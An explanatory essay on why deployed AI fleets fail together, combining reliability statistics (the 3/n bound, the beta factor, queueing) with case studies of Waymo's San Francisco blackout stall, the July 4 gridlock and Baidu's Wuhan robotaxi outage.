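# Finding the Rare Events That Make All Deployed AI Systems Fail at Once

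## Why testing one system at a time misses shared failures

Correlated failures occur together more often than they would if each system failed independently. Nuclear engineers, electricity planners and bank supervisors have worried about them for decades, because a backup is of little use when the same event disables both it and the main system. AI systems are prone to correlated failures because developers usually deploy many copies of the same system. A robotaxi company installs the same driving software in every car, and one language model may answer questions for millions of people on the same afternoon.

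In most tests of AI systems, a tester runs one copy on many inputs, counts the errors and reports the error rate. That rate helps predict how often a user will get a bad answer or a car will brake for no reason, but it doesn't show whether the errors will come one by one or all at once.

An *instance* is one running copy of an AI system, such as one robotaxi or one chatbot session. A *fleet* is all the instances that run the same system or depend on the same services, so products from two companies belong to the same fleet if they call the same hosted model. A *shared cause* is one event or fault that reaches many instances at the same time. A *tail event* is a shared cause that is very unlikely in any given period but causes very large losses.

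### Four kinds of shared cause

Some shared causes of failure come from outside the system. Storms, earthquakes, festival crowds and power cuts change conditions for every instance in a region at once, as when a blackout stalled a fleet of robotaxis in San Francisco. The instances can fail in the same hour without any internal fault, because they all face a situation that was rare in their training and testing.

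Other causes lie in shared infrastructure, such as a cloud data centre, a mobile network, a login service, or the remote staff who assist driverless cars that can't determine how to proceed. This infrastructure can break down or run out of capacity. Twenty operators can look after a thousand cars as long as few need help at once, but a test with one car won't reveal a shortage because an operator will always be free.

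Instances also share software, and those running the same model share weights (the numbers a model learns in training). A faulty update can reach a whole fleet within hours. An input that misleads one copy of a model will tend to mislead the others, and experiments have found that even models from different developers make some of the same errors.

The remaining kind of failure comes from shared reactions to the same information and involves no fault in any part. Suppose many trading agents receive the same headline and all sell within a minute. The sales push the price down, and the lower price prompts more sales. Selling may have been the right decision for each agent alone, so the behaviour that causes the crash would pass a test of a single agent.

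These kinds can overlap, as when a storm cuts the power to a mobile network, but sorting them is useful because each kind affects a different set of instances. A storm affects one region, a cloud outage affects one provider's customers, and a bad update may affect every car in every city.

Those sets grow larger when many applications depend on a few models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a small number of general-purpose models, mostly from the United States and China, that support applications in healthcare, finance, education and other fields and together affect billions of people. A fault in one of these models can spread to every application that depends on it. Buying from several developers may not remove the problem, because separately built models seem to process information in similar ways and so may share weaknesses. The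 variety of uses also makes thorough testing before release very difficult, and repairs after release disrupt everyone who relies on the model. The report adds that wider adoption since January 2025 has increased the number of potential points of failure. It establishes how many people and services are exposed but does not estimate how often a failure on that scale should occur, and the usual test results cannot provide that estimate.

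### Two fleets with the same average

Suppose two fleets have 1,000 instances each. In fleet A, every instance fails on 0.1% of days, independently of the others. In fleet B, all 1,000 instances fail together on 0.1% of days and work perfectly on the rest. A single instance has the same long-run failure rate in either fleet, so testing instances one at a time cannot distinguish the fleets, no matter how long the testing continues.

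| | Fleet A | Fleet B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a given instance fails on a given day | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Average failures per day across the fleet | 1 | 1 |
| Share of days with no failure at all | 37% | 99.9% |
| Likely worst day in ten years | about 6 failures | 1,000 failures |

The two fleets have the same average number of failures but cause different amounts of harm. If the instances are cars that stall, fleet A needs about one tow crew a day. A company with enough crews to recover ten cars a day would run short less than once in 200,000 years. Fleet B needs no crews for years and then needs a thousand in one afternoon, when the stalled cars would also block the roads the crews need to use.

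Watching the whole fleet helps rule out behavior like fleet A's within a week, but a year of watching may not reveal behavior like fleet B's. Fleet A gets through a week without a failure less than once in a thousand weeks, so seven days without a failure are strong evidence that a fleet does not behave like A. Fleet B has a 69% chance of getting through a year without a failure. After a year like that, B's log would look the same as the log of a fleet that never fails, and anyone who compared it with A's would probably rank B as the safer fleet.

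### Why a larger fleet does not supply more evidence

Statisticians have a standard way to bound the probability of an event that has not yet been observed. Suppose n days have passed without a shared failure, and let p be the unknown probability of one on any given day. The chance of n clean days in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which that chance falls to 5%; if p were any higher, so long a clean run would have less than a 5% chance. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), the exact form that *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* derives for clinical studies with no adverse events. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the bound is about 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this shortcut, for n above 30, to surgeons reporting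 complication rates of zero.

The bound depends on what counts as one of the n observations, because the derivation requires them to be independent. Patients in a trial are roughly independent, but a thousand cars on the same streets under the same power grid are not, at least where blackouts are concerned. A thousand cars that run for a year give 365 daily observations of shared conditions, not 365,000. After a year without a shared failure, the correct bound is 3/365 per day, or about one shared failure every four months. A company that counted every car separately would get 3/365,000 per day, or about one every 330 years.

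In the 69% of years when nothing goes wrong in Fleet B, the pooled calculation gives an upper bound more than 120 times lower than the fleet's true failure rate. Adding cars makes the error worse because it increases the denominator without adding evidence.

Pooling is legitimate for other failures. The research organisation RAND used human driving as its benchmark for driverless cars. In 2013, the United States had 32,719 road deaths over nearly 3 trillion miles, or 1.09 per 100 million miles. To demonstrate such a rate with 95% confidence, driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a failure. This is the 3/n bound again, with miles in place of days. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* converts that distance into the work of a fleet of 100 cars. Adding miles across cars makes sense for a crash that starts with one car and one pedestrian. But extra miles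 driven under the same working traffic lights add no evidence about what happens when the lights go out.

The number of observations a fleet provides depends on the cause of the failure. If the thousand cars are spread over ten cities with separate grids, a year yields up to 3,650 observations of local power failure, but only 365 of a fault in software that all ten cities run. Even 365 may be too high, because neighbouring days resemble each other. A week-long heatwave is closer to one observation than to seven. The inference also rests on "invariance in a system and the way it is used", as Lorenzo Strigini put it in an exchange about the RAND figures that Jones (2025) quotes in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a system-safety mailing list. An update to the driving software breaks that assumption, so the count restarts at zero for any failure the new version could introduce.

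By this route, a company would need about 30 years without a shared failure, on unchanged software, to show that such failures happen less than once a decade, and few companies will wait that long. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* deals with events that could happen but have not yet appeared in the data, and argues that analysts should use relevant information from other sources. It also warns that deliberately cautious upper bounds can backfire when used in later predictions or decisions. For a robotaxi fleet, the outside information might be the local electricity company's outage records, which go back to long before the first robotaxi. Those records can show how often the power fails, but only a test or an incident will show how the cars behave when it does.

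### The beta factor

Real fleets fall somewhere between A and B. Nuclear engineers needed a way to describe that middle ground, because a reactor's safety systems consist of redundant units (two pumps where one would do) and the point of the second pump is lost if both stop together. Their simplest tool is the beta-factor model. Let Q be the probability that a given unit fails. A fraction β of that probability comes from shared causes, which disable all the units at once, and the remaining 1 − β comes from independent faults. For two units, the joint failure rate, meaning how often both fail on the same occasion, is approximately

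βQ + ((1 − β)Q)²

With Q = 0.001 and β = 0.1, the shared term is 0.0001 and the independent term is less than one in a million, so the pair fails about once in 10,000 occasions. Assuming independence would give an estimate of one in a million (0.001 × 0.001), which is a hundred times too low.

Adding a third identical unit would cut the joint failure rate to one in a billion if failures were independent, but with β at 0.1 the rate stays at about one in 10,000, because the shared term does not depend on the number of units. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, apply the same reasoning to safeguards against harmful AI behaviour. Ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time will all fail together once in ten billion occasions if they are independent, and once in ten if they are perfectly correlated. Dung and Mai compare seven alignment techniques against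 seven conditions that might defeat them, and tentatively conclude that many of the techniques share weaknesses.

Fleet A has a β of 0 and fleet B has a β of 1. A fleet of 1,000 instances with the same 0.1% daily failure rate and a β of 0.1 would have roughly one isolated failure a day and one total failure every 27 years. After five years, its operator would have about 1,600 isolated failures to study and probably no total failures.

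Ideally, the value of β comes from records of past failures. Where those are thin, engineers can score the design instead. *Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures in High Safety-significant Safety-related Digital Instrumentation* (2022) uses a scheme with eight categories. The worst grade in all eight gives a β of 0.3, and the best in all eight gives 0.001. Scoring a design this way is better than guessing, but it still relies on judgment.

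The all-or-nothing assumption is also crude, since a network fault may strand a tenth of a fleet and leave the rest moving. Lagos and Ávila (2026), in *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure*, study repair decisions under several models of simultaneous failure. In one, the binomial failure rate model, each unit fails with some probability less than one when a shock arrives.

A deeper problem is that β averages over causes that behave very differently. Wishart, Kiper and Beckton (2026), in *Review of the Causal Alpha Factor Method*, examined data from American nuclear plants on a closely related quantity, the share of failure events that disable both of two units. The share was about 2% averaged over all causes, but about 22% for extreme environmental stress, such as debris clogging a cooling-water intake. They argue that analysts should leave such failures out of a general-purpose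 β and model them as consequences of the particular event that set them off. The same seems to apply to AI fleets, where a figure for shared failure in ordinary weeks is a poor guide to shared failure during an extreme event.

Their review also shows the limits of the data. The industry logged 434 common-cause events between 1997 and 2020, a record that no AI fleet can match, yet about a quarter of the cause-specific estimates were so uncertain that the reviewers would drop them from future datasets. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has noted that uncertainties in how analysts group similar components can lead them to overestimate shared failure, so the errors won't necessarily all understate the risk.

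### Finding the condition and estimating its risk

Anticipating shared failures therefore requires finding the condition that would make the instances fail together and estimating how likely that condition is and how much harm would follow. Success at one of these tasks does not bring success at the other. In *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) make a similar distinction between identification ("What could happen?") and analysis, which covers likelihood and impact. They take it from the risk-management standard ISO 31000, and they need both steps because "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents".

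The 3/n bound helps only with estimation, because it sets an upper limit on the probability of shared failure but doesn't identify how one might occur. An example that Wishart and colleagues take from a nuclear guidance document illustrates discovery. Maintenance staff fail to seal a pump's control cabinet properly, which causes no problem until a steam leak fills the room with humid air and the pump fails. The unsealed cabinet is a hidden weakness and the leak is the trigger. An inspector could describe this whole chain without knowing how often steam leaks occur.

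Once someone has found the condition, the estimate is easier to make because it splits into three parts: the probability of the condition, the probability that the fleet fails when it arises, and the loss if the fleet does fail. Public records may supply the probability of a blackout. A simulation or a staged trial may show how the cars respond to one. The loss depends on where the cars stop, how long they stay there and who needs the road. The operator can't estimate any of these parts for a condition that nobody has thought of, and has only the clean log and a bound of 3/n.

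## The San Francisco blackout that stalled a robotaxi fleet

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Traffic lights went dark, and many of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped at or in the middle of intersections. Waymo, which leads the American robotaxi market, had about 1,000 cars in the city at the time, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

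When a Waymo car's software is uncertain how to proceed, it can send a question to remote assistance staff, who advise the car but don't steer it. At a dark traffic light, the software treats the intersection as a four-way stop, as a human driver should. Sometimes the car also requests confirmation from remote staff that it is safe to go and waits for the answer, which comes promptly on most days.

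### From the first dark signals to the suspension

The most detailed record of the day is Waymo (2026), which the company filed on 30 January with the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi rides in the state. Three weeks earlier, Waymo's representative had declined to give the commission a timeline or the number of stalled cars, citing trade secrets, as Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* reported.

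Waymo's first reports of dark signals came around noon, but the electricity company, PG&E, says the outage began at 1:09 PM and peaked two hours later, with about 130,000 customers affected (Smart Cities Dive, 2025). At about 3 PM, Waymo began calling some cars back to the depot because its own buildings had lost power. The cars still on the road were having no notable trouble with the dark signals. At about 5 PM, requests to remote assistance rose far above normal, answers slowed down, and some cars stood waiting at dark intersections. Waymo suspended its ride service at about 5:55 PM, tried to park the cars or bring them in, and resumed service the next day.

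The fleet therefore coped with dark signals for about five hours before it failed. Anyone who checked on the cars at 4 PM would have concluded that they could handle a blackout. The filing does not explain why the overload came two hours after the outage peaked.

Accounts of the suspension differ a little. Waymo wrote in a 23 December blog post, *Autonomously navigating the real world*, that it paused service as the outage persisted and officials urged residents to stay off the streets. San Francisco's mayor, Daniel Lurie, told reporters that he called the company's chief executive after hearing of Waymos blocking emergency vehicles, and asked for the cars to come off the road immediately.

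### 1,593 stops by 829 cars

Between noon and 11 PM, 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the area without power. Together they had 1,593 "stoppage events", which the commission defines as stops of two minutes or more in which a car cannot proceed without outside help.

Some public accounts seem to have counted each of those stops as a separate car. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority, in SFCTA (2026), wrote that over 1,500 robotaxis had stalled, and KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) gives a similar number, but only 829 cars were in the area. The average was just under two stops per car. The filing does not give the number of different cars that stopped.

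The number of stops is also hard to interpret. Waymo points out that not all of them happened at dark signals, and that some cars stopped because of heavy traffic, erratic drivers or ordinary obstacles such as a congested merge. The company argues that only an expert review of each stop could establish whether the car needed help. But Waymo keeps its routine stoppage figures confidential, so outsiders cannot subtract the number of stops on a normal Saturday. The count also treats a two-minute stop the same as a two-hour one. According to SFCTA, Waymo declined at a city hearing on 2 March 2026 to disclose how long its disabled cars had obstructed traffic.

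In over 96% of the stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. People had to retrieve the remaining cars, 62 by Waymo's count and at least 63 by the city's, although some had parked out of the way of traffic. Waymo knows of two cars that first responders moved themselves.

A few cars did far more harm than the rest. According to SFCTA, at least three Waymos directly hindered emergency services by delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout.

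Waymo's phone line for first responders also failed. Mary Ellen Carroll, who heads the city's Department of Emergency Management, told the hearing that dispatchers had called it 31 times and spent long periods on hold, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. One dispatcher waited 53 minutes. Waymo attributed the delays to the same surge in requests that had stalled the cars. The hotline was therefore a poor backup, because the city was least likely to get through when many cars were stuck and it needed the line most.

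### How a queue can fail only at full size

In the first days after the blackout, outside experts suspected that the mobile network had failed and cut the cars off from remote assistance. Waymo says the cars sent more requests than its staff could answer promptly. A small worked example shows how this could happen even if every car and every staff member did their job correctly.

The figures in this example are invented, except for the number of agents. It matches the 70 remote operators that Waymo said it employs for about 3,000 cars across the country, according to KQED. Each request takes an agent one minute, and each car drives for four minutes after each answer before sending another request. Let N be the number of cars in the blackout and R the number of minutes a car waits for an answer. Each car sends a request every 4 + R minutes, so the fleet sends N/(4 + R) requests a minute. The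 agents can answer at most 70 a minute.

With 20 cars, an agent is always free. Every answer takes about one minute, and the fleet sends only four requests a minute. With 800 cars, one-minute answers would mean 160 requests a minute, more than twice what the agents can handle. The queue grows until so many cars are standing still that new requests slow to 70 a minute. At that point 800/(4 + R) = 70, which gives

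R = 800/70 − 4 ≈ 7.4 minutes

| Cars in the blackout | Requests per minute if every answer took one minute | Actual response time |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4 | 1 minute |
| 200 | 40 | 1 minute |
| 350 | 70 | 1 minute |
| 420 | 84 | 2 minutes |
| 600 | 120 | 4.6 minutes |
| 800 | 160 | 7.4 minutes |

The response time stays flat up to 350 cars and then rises by a minute for every 70 cars added. Real requests arrive irregularly, so responses would begin to slow somewhat before 350. An engineer who ran trials with 20, 100 and 300 cars would get nearly the same result each time and would have no trend to extrapolate. With 420 or more cars, every request leaves a car stopped for at least two minutes. With 800, about 520 are stopped at any moment.

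Each car in this example would pass a test on its own, and the fleet would pass in any small outage. Waymo's history seems to have been similar. The company wrote in its blog post that it had set up the confirmation checks "out of an abundance of caution" during its early deployment, that they had worked in smaller outages, and that it was now adjusting them to the current size of the fleet.

However, the example does not match what happened that evening. Even if each of the 7,000 crossings had prompted a one-minute request, 70 free agents could have handled them all in 100 minutes, and the crossings were spread over a much longer period. So the average load cannot explain the backlog. The requests may have bunched together after 5 PM or taken much longer than a minute each, and some agents must have been busy with cars in other cities.

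Poor handling of the queue could also have made the delays worse. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina, raised this possibility the day after the blackout in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*. He wrote that the industry has inadequate systems for sorting and assigning requests once they exceed capacity, and that a bad system can make delays spiral beyond what the staff shortage would cause. He noticed that some of the stalled robotaxis were blocking others. If five cars are stopped in a line, none can move until an agent answers the first car's request. Agents who treat each car as a separate case may spend time on the four behind it, which still can't move and may have to request help again.

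### Whether Waymo should have foreseen it

Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser to the federal road safety agency, told Axios that the failure was "not an edge case", since California loses power all the time. Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies the safety of driverless cars, called it "entirely foreseeable". In an Associated Press story carried by Fortune, he blamed an "operational management failure" rather than the cars' software, saying that Waymo could not help so many cars at once and should have suspended service as soon as its cars began to have problems.

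Critics could also point to warnings from before the blackout. In late 2024 an advisory committee to the US Department of Transportation recommended scenario planning and "break-the-glass plans" for emergencies. On 14 October 2025, Walker Smith and Matthew Wansley, a professor at the Cardozo School of Law, circulated a draft paper arguing that regulators should make robotaxi companies take part in simulated emergencies, so that officials don't have to wait for a real one to find out whether the companies can cope.

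The published version, *Regulating Robotaxis* (Walker Smith and Wansley, 2026), lists problems to plan for, including lost communications, overwhelmed remote assistants and stopped cars that become obstructions. That list fits the evening of 20 December fairly well. They updated the article after the blackout, so the final text is weak evidence of what they had foreseen, but in his post of 21 December Walker Smith attributed essentially the same list to their earlier work.

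San Francisco had also seen a smaller stall. On 11 August 2023, a day after state regulators approved a large expansion of robotaxi service, about ten cars from Waymo's rival Cruise stopped on two narrow streets in the North Beach neighbourhood, Fortune (2023) reported. Cruise blamed the Outside Lands music festival, several miles away, for overloading the mobile network. The police supported this explanation at first, according to the San Francisco Chronicle's *Cruise blames Outside Lands for driverless car traffic fiasco in San Francisco* (2023).

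Within days Cruise changed its account. KTVU's *Outside Lands not to blame* (2023) reports the later version, in which a pedestrian deliberately obstructed one car, and other Cruise cars picking up or dropping off riders queued behind it. The jam lasted about 15 minutes. Cruise still acknowledged that limited bandwidth had slowed its remote advisers, and that this delay and the crowds had forced its field staff to move several cars near the festival. Aaron Peskin, a city supervisor, replied that whatever had stopped the cars, the advisers had been unable to reach them in time.

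The Cruise stall was more complicated than the simple network failure that early reports described, and it is an imperfect precedent for a blackout in which Waymo had too few people free to answer. But more than two years before the blackout, it showed that one stuck car can hold up a line of others and that remote help can slow down just when a crowd makes it necessary. Even earlier, in the months before the 2023 approval, San Francisco's transport and fire departments flagged dozens of reports of robotaxis standing still and blocking traffic.

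Waymo replied that this outage was different because of its size. In its filing, the company called the blackout a "novel challenge" and stressed that its cars had recognised dark signals correctly in the vast majority of cases. It told the commission that the event had raised no safety or reliability issues that the current rulemaking should address.

This defence has some merit. A blackout across a third of the city is much rarer than a failed traffic light, and some of the experts who found the failure obvious first suspected the wrong cause. They had expected robotaxis to get stuck in an emergency but didn't know which part of the operation would fail.

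Still, the critics have the stronger case. Waymo knew that its cars asked for confirmation at some dark signals, and smaller outages should have shown how often. It also knew how many cars and assistants it had. Multiplying the rate of requests per car by the size of the fleet, then comparing the result with what the assistants could handle, would have given at least a rough warning. A blackout was easy to foresee, but Waymo seems not to have estimated how its whole operation would respond to one.

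### What Waymo and California changed

By the end of January, Waymo had introduced two changes to address the backlog. An internal alert now goes off when requests about dark signals suddenly increase, so staff can react sooner. Waymo can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context so they request fewer confirmations.

In the worked example, marking the region is the more effective of the two measures. If it led the 800 cars to request help once every 20 minutes of driving instead of every four, they would send about 38 requests a minute and answers would again take one minute. Doubling the staff to 140 would only cut the response time to 1.7 minutes. An alert doesn't shorten the queue by itself. To get back to one-minute answers, the company would have to take 450 of the 800 cars off the road. Those cars would need somewhere to go, and on 20 December Waymo's own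 facilities had also lost power.

Fewer confirmations also mean that the cars cross more dark intersections on their own. Waymo introduced the checks as a precaution, and it expects the cars to cross "more decisively" without them. If the checks were catching real mistakes, the change could reduce the risk of a mass stall but cause more individual crashes. Waymo should be able to measure the crash risk by testing one car at a time.

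The company also told supervisors that it had set up a triage system for operational problems, given hotline staff more training and improved its staffing for major incidents. It would not say how many people it had added. Chinmay Jain, a director of product management at Waymo, said the company analyses demand for remote assistance in detail and can provide more when necessary. KQED reported that supervisors remained sceptical.

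California had already passed a law on part of the problem. Assembly Bill 1777, which became law in September 2024, requires companies with driverless cars to run a dedicated telephone line for emergency officials. A remote human operator with "situational awareness" must answer within 30 seconds, according to the text on FindLaw. Each car must also carry a two-way voice device, and the operator must be able to immobilise or move the car, according to CalMatters' *AB 1777* (2024). These duties took effect on 1 July 2026, half a year after the dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold.

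The law also lets emergency officials declare an area off limits. The company then has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid it. At the March hearing, the city's fire and emergency departments asked Waymo to build such notices into its software. Sam Cooper, who manages the company's incident response programme, said he couldn't commit to that on the spot. California's Department of Motor Vehicles has since written these "avoidance areas" into its regulations.

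However, the 30-second rule covers calls from officials, not requests from cars. A company could answer every firefighter on time while hundreds of its cars waited in a queue. It could also move staff from the queue to the phones, which would make the cars wait longer and give officials more reason to call.

### The fireworks of 4 July 2026

The law had been in force for three days when the fleet got stuck again. An estimated 100,000 people came to San Francisco on 4 July for fireworks launched from the Golden Gate Bridge. ABC7 San Francisco's *Half-mile bus lines, crippling gridlock* (2026) reports that the city's transit system could not cope with 41,000 additional riders. The bridge was closed to traffic. When the crowd tried to leave, dozens of Waymos became stranded in the Presidio, the park at the southern end of the bridge.

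KQED's *SF Supervisor to Launch Inquiry on Waymo's July Fourth Traffic Meltdown* (2026) reported that more than 30 Waymo cars blocked the show's only parking area for hours. Another long line of them stood on a key connecting road. Waymo confirmed that some cars ran out of battery in the traffic and that tow trucks had to remove them, but it has not said how many (Barmann, 2026, *Uber Is Blaming Waymo For July 4th Traffic Fiasco In SF*).

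It is hard to establish how much of the gridlock the robotaxis caused. Uber, which competes with Waymo, told city supervisors that a few obstructions can paralyse an area with so few ways in and out. In Uber's data, 66% of its drivers in the Presidio were moving at 10 miles per hour or less at 9 PM, twice the share on a busy air-show Saturday the previous October. That suggests a severe jam, but it doesn't separate the effect of the Waymos from that of the crowd. Rafael Mandelman, the president of the Board of Supervisors, wants the state to consider banning Waymo during major events, but even he described the stalled cars as only one part of a "stew of bad things".

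The empty batteries were a new kind of shared failure. On a normal evening, cars run low at different times and leave to recharge. In the Presidio, cars running low couldn't get out, and each one that ran out held up the cars behind it while they used up their own charge.

Marking a blackout region would not have helped that night, because traffic and crowds caused the trouble, not dark signals. The new alert, as Waymo described it to the commission, probably would not have helped either, since it counts requests about dark signals. A broader alert for any surge in requests might have prompted Waymo to stop sending cars into the area.

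Extra staff and better triage could have helped some of the cars, but many people in the area reported losing mobile service. In *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026), Koopman told ABC7 San Francisco that a car without communications cannot get help, and that even with communications a few dozen assistants could not free 100 cars at once. The 30-second hotline would have let a police officer reach a human operator, but that operator could do nothing for a car with an empty battery and little for one with no room to move.

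The power to keep the fleet out of an area was the measure most likely to help, provided that officials had used it early. Lurie wrote in a letter to the state's transportation secretary that Waymo's cars were struggling with traffic and pedestrians even before the fireworks began, according to KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State* (2026). A late-afternoon order to avoid the Presidio would have kept many cars out of the jam. By the end of the show, an order to leave would have reached cars that could not move. Waymo could also have set such a boundary without waiting for an official to request it.

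Lurie asked the state to make robotaxi companies "prove it before you deploy it" for major events and traffic breakdowns. Waymo answered by listing large events it had served successfully, including the Super Bowl, the NBA All-Star Weekend and World Cup matches (Barmann, 2026, *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle*). That record proves little, because each event counts as only one observation. By the 95% bound, even ten large events without a jam would be compatible with a one-in-four chance of a jam at the next.

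Better proof would have to come from deliberate tests. Koopman has suggested that Waymo hold mock disaster drills and invite city officials. Walker Smith and Wansley want companies to show in simulations what their fleets would do if debris or water covered the roads, or if police were directing traffic by hand at hundreds of intersections. The drills and simulations would both have to include the assistants, the hotline and the depots as well as the cars. Most simulation methods developed for driving software leave out those other parts.

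They would also have to be repeated as the fleet grows. Cummings and Koopman both argue that operators should face additional permit requirements once their fleets pass a certain size, according to *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises*, a Reuters analysis carried by iTiger. In the worked example that size would be about 350 cars, and a permit trial with 300 would not have revealed the problem.

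## The Wuhan outage that stopped about a hundred robotaxis

On the evening of 31 March 2026, driverless taxis from Baidu's robotaxi service, Apollo Go, stopped in the middle of roads across Wuhan, a large city in central China. According to Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026), police received the first reports at 8:57 PM, and the local fleet had more than 1,000 cars. The problem was in the systems supporting the cars. The streets seem to have been normal, unlike in San Francisco, where a blackout had overloaded Waymo's remote staff.

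Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026) cites a video in which a traffic police officer said at least 100 cars had stopped. Later accounts range from 80 to about 200. If the officer was right, roughly a tenth of the fleet failed. Baidu has not explained why the rest were unaffected. Some cars were presumably parked or charging, but if others kept driving normally, how they differed from the stalled cars would be a good clue to the cause.

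### Passengers on the elevated roads

Many of the robotaxis stopped on Wuhan's second and third ring roads, where several drivers failed to swerve in time and hit them from behind. Police reported no injuries. Passengers could still open the doors, but some were afraid to step out into heavy traffic.

One of them, Lu Guanggu, was on an elevated stretch of the Third Ring Road. Lu's 20-minute trip took nearly two hours, according to *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026). The app showed the trip as still active, and customer service did not answer. After about half an hour, an automated message in the car cited a "network issue". The car left the main carriageway only after the in-car SOS system responded.

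Another passenger who pressed the same button reached an agent within seconds, heard that the network had failed, and got out, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026). A different passenger pressed it repeatedly, and the system hung up each time. That passenger got through to customer service after more than 20 calls, but rescue staff still didn't come, according to 凤凰网科技's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026).

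### What is known about the cause

The police attributed the outage to a suspected "system failure", a term that covers almost any cause. On 2 April an official at the city's transport bureau said an investigation was under way and the authorities would publish its findings. According to FintecDaily, Baidu had disclosed neither the cause nor the repairs by 5 September. No official findings seem to have appeared since.

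Most press reports attribute the outage to a lost connection. 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉"趴窝"百日* (2026), published a hundred days after the outage, reports that the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud platform and automatically stopped where they were. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that a communication breakdown was more likely than a fault in the driving software because so many cars had stopped together. The messages to passengers, which cited a "network issue", also fit this account, but a company might tell customers that before it knows what went wrong.

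One unnamed source, cited by Carscoops (2026), says instead that Baidu's engineers ordered the cars to stop and collect data on the spot. This is hard to reconcile with a lost connection, since an order can only reach a car that is connected. The lost-connection account has more support, but none of the published evidence comes from the cars' logs.

Apollo Go had smaller failures in Wuhan before this outage. FintecDaily reported that several of its cars stalled and caused a traffic jam in July 2024, and that a map fault forced the company to suspend service that August.

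### The minimal risk condition

If the press reports are right, the cars did what their designers intended. When a driverless car can't continue, it needs to enter some safe state, which engineers call the minimal risk condition. The term comes from SAE J3016, which defines the industry's levels of automation. The Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium's *Minimal Risk Condition Behaviors* (2019) summarises the purpose of this state as reducing the risk of a crash when the car cannot or should not complete its trip.

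*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) points out that a "minimal risk condition" is only a stable stop, and the risk need not be minimal in any objective sense. Stopping in a traffic lane can qualify. The standards body ISO (2024) has published test procedures for the two simplest manoeuvres, a straight stop and a stop within the lane.

Bryant Walker Smith, the law professor who criticised Waymo's handling of its queue, has long argued for a stricter definition. In a 2022 post for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, he distinguished the state a driving system can reach from the state people should expect it to reach. The expected state depends on the road and the rest of the vehicle, but not on the driving system's own limits.

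Walker Smith gave three examples. If a driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic or a blizzard blocks a narrow road, no driver could reach the shoulder, so no one should expect more than a stop in the lane. If a collision with a deer destroys the car's sensors, stopping in the lane may also be the best the system can manage, but this counts as a failure of the driving system because the car can still move and the shoulder is still there. He would therefore require, as a minimum, that the car stop outside the active lanes unless the road or the rest of the vehicle prevents it.

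Walker Smith argued that the levels of automation lose their meaning without a minimum standard for stopping. A Level 4 system is supposed to reach a minimal risk condition without human help, while a Level 3 system may need a person to take over. If any stop counts as a minimal risk condition, every system that can brake qualifies as Level 4. After the San Francisco blackout, he repeated the point about cars that pause in a live lane to wait for remote assistance, and suggested that they might be better labeled Level 3.

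By the same reasoning, a lost connection does not justify blocking a lane, because a human driver with no phone signal can still pull over. Lu's car eventually left the carriageway, so at least one of the stalled cars had somewhere better to stop.

### One stopped car and a hundred

Designers usually judge a stop from the point of view of the car that makes it. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) describes their reasoning, which is that a car that moves less has fewer chances to hit something. The paper adds that this reasoning assumes the surrounding traffic can adapt to a stationary vehicle. That is often true for one car on a wide road, since drivers go around it and a crew soon arrives.

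When a hundred cars stop at once, they have to share the crews. Suppose a company has ten crews in a city and each takes 20 minutes to reach and remove a car. These figures are invented, but the pattern does not depend on them.

| Cars blocking a lane | Crews | Time until the last car is gone | Total blocked time, all cars added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 20 minutes | 20 minutes |
| 10 | 10 | 20 minutes | 200 minutes |
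| 100 | 10 | 200 minutes | 11,000 minutes |
| 100 | 20 | 100 minutes | 6,000 minutes |

A hundred cars stopped at once produce 550 times as much blocked time as one car, because most of them have to wait while crews clear other cars. If each minute in a live lane carries the same risk of a rear-end collision, the expected number of collisions also rises 550-fold. Traffic jams that delay the crews could raise that number further.

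In November 2026, Baidu's founder, Robin Li, put Apollo Go's safety record at about ten times that of human drivers, according to Gasgoo's *Robin Li states at APEC that Apollo Go's safety record is approximately* (2026). The Wuhan outage would hardly change a conventional safety record like this one. It would add a few collisions without injuries, but the hours that passengers spent stuck on elevated roads would not count.

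### The case for stopping in the lane

Pulling over can be dangerous. In October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco struck a pedestrian whom a human driver had knocked into its path. The car stopped, then tried to pull over with the pedestrian trapped underneath, dragging her 20 feet (Gioino, 2026, *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch*). If the car had stayed stopped in its lane, it would have blocked traffic but done her less harm.

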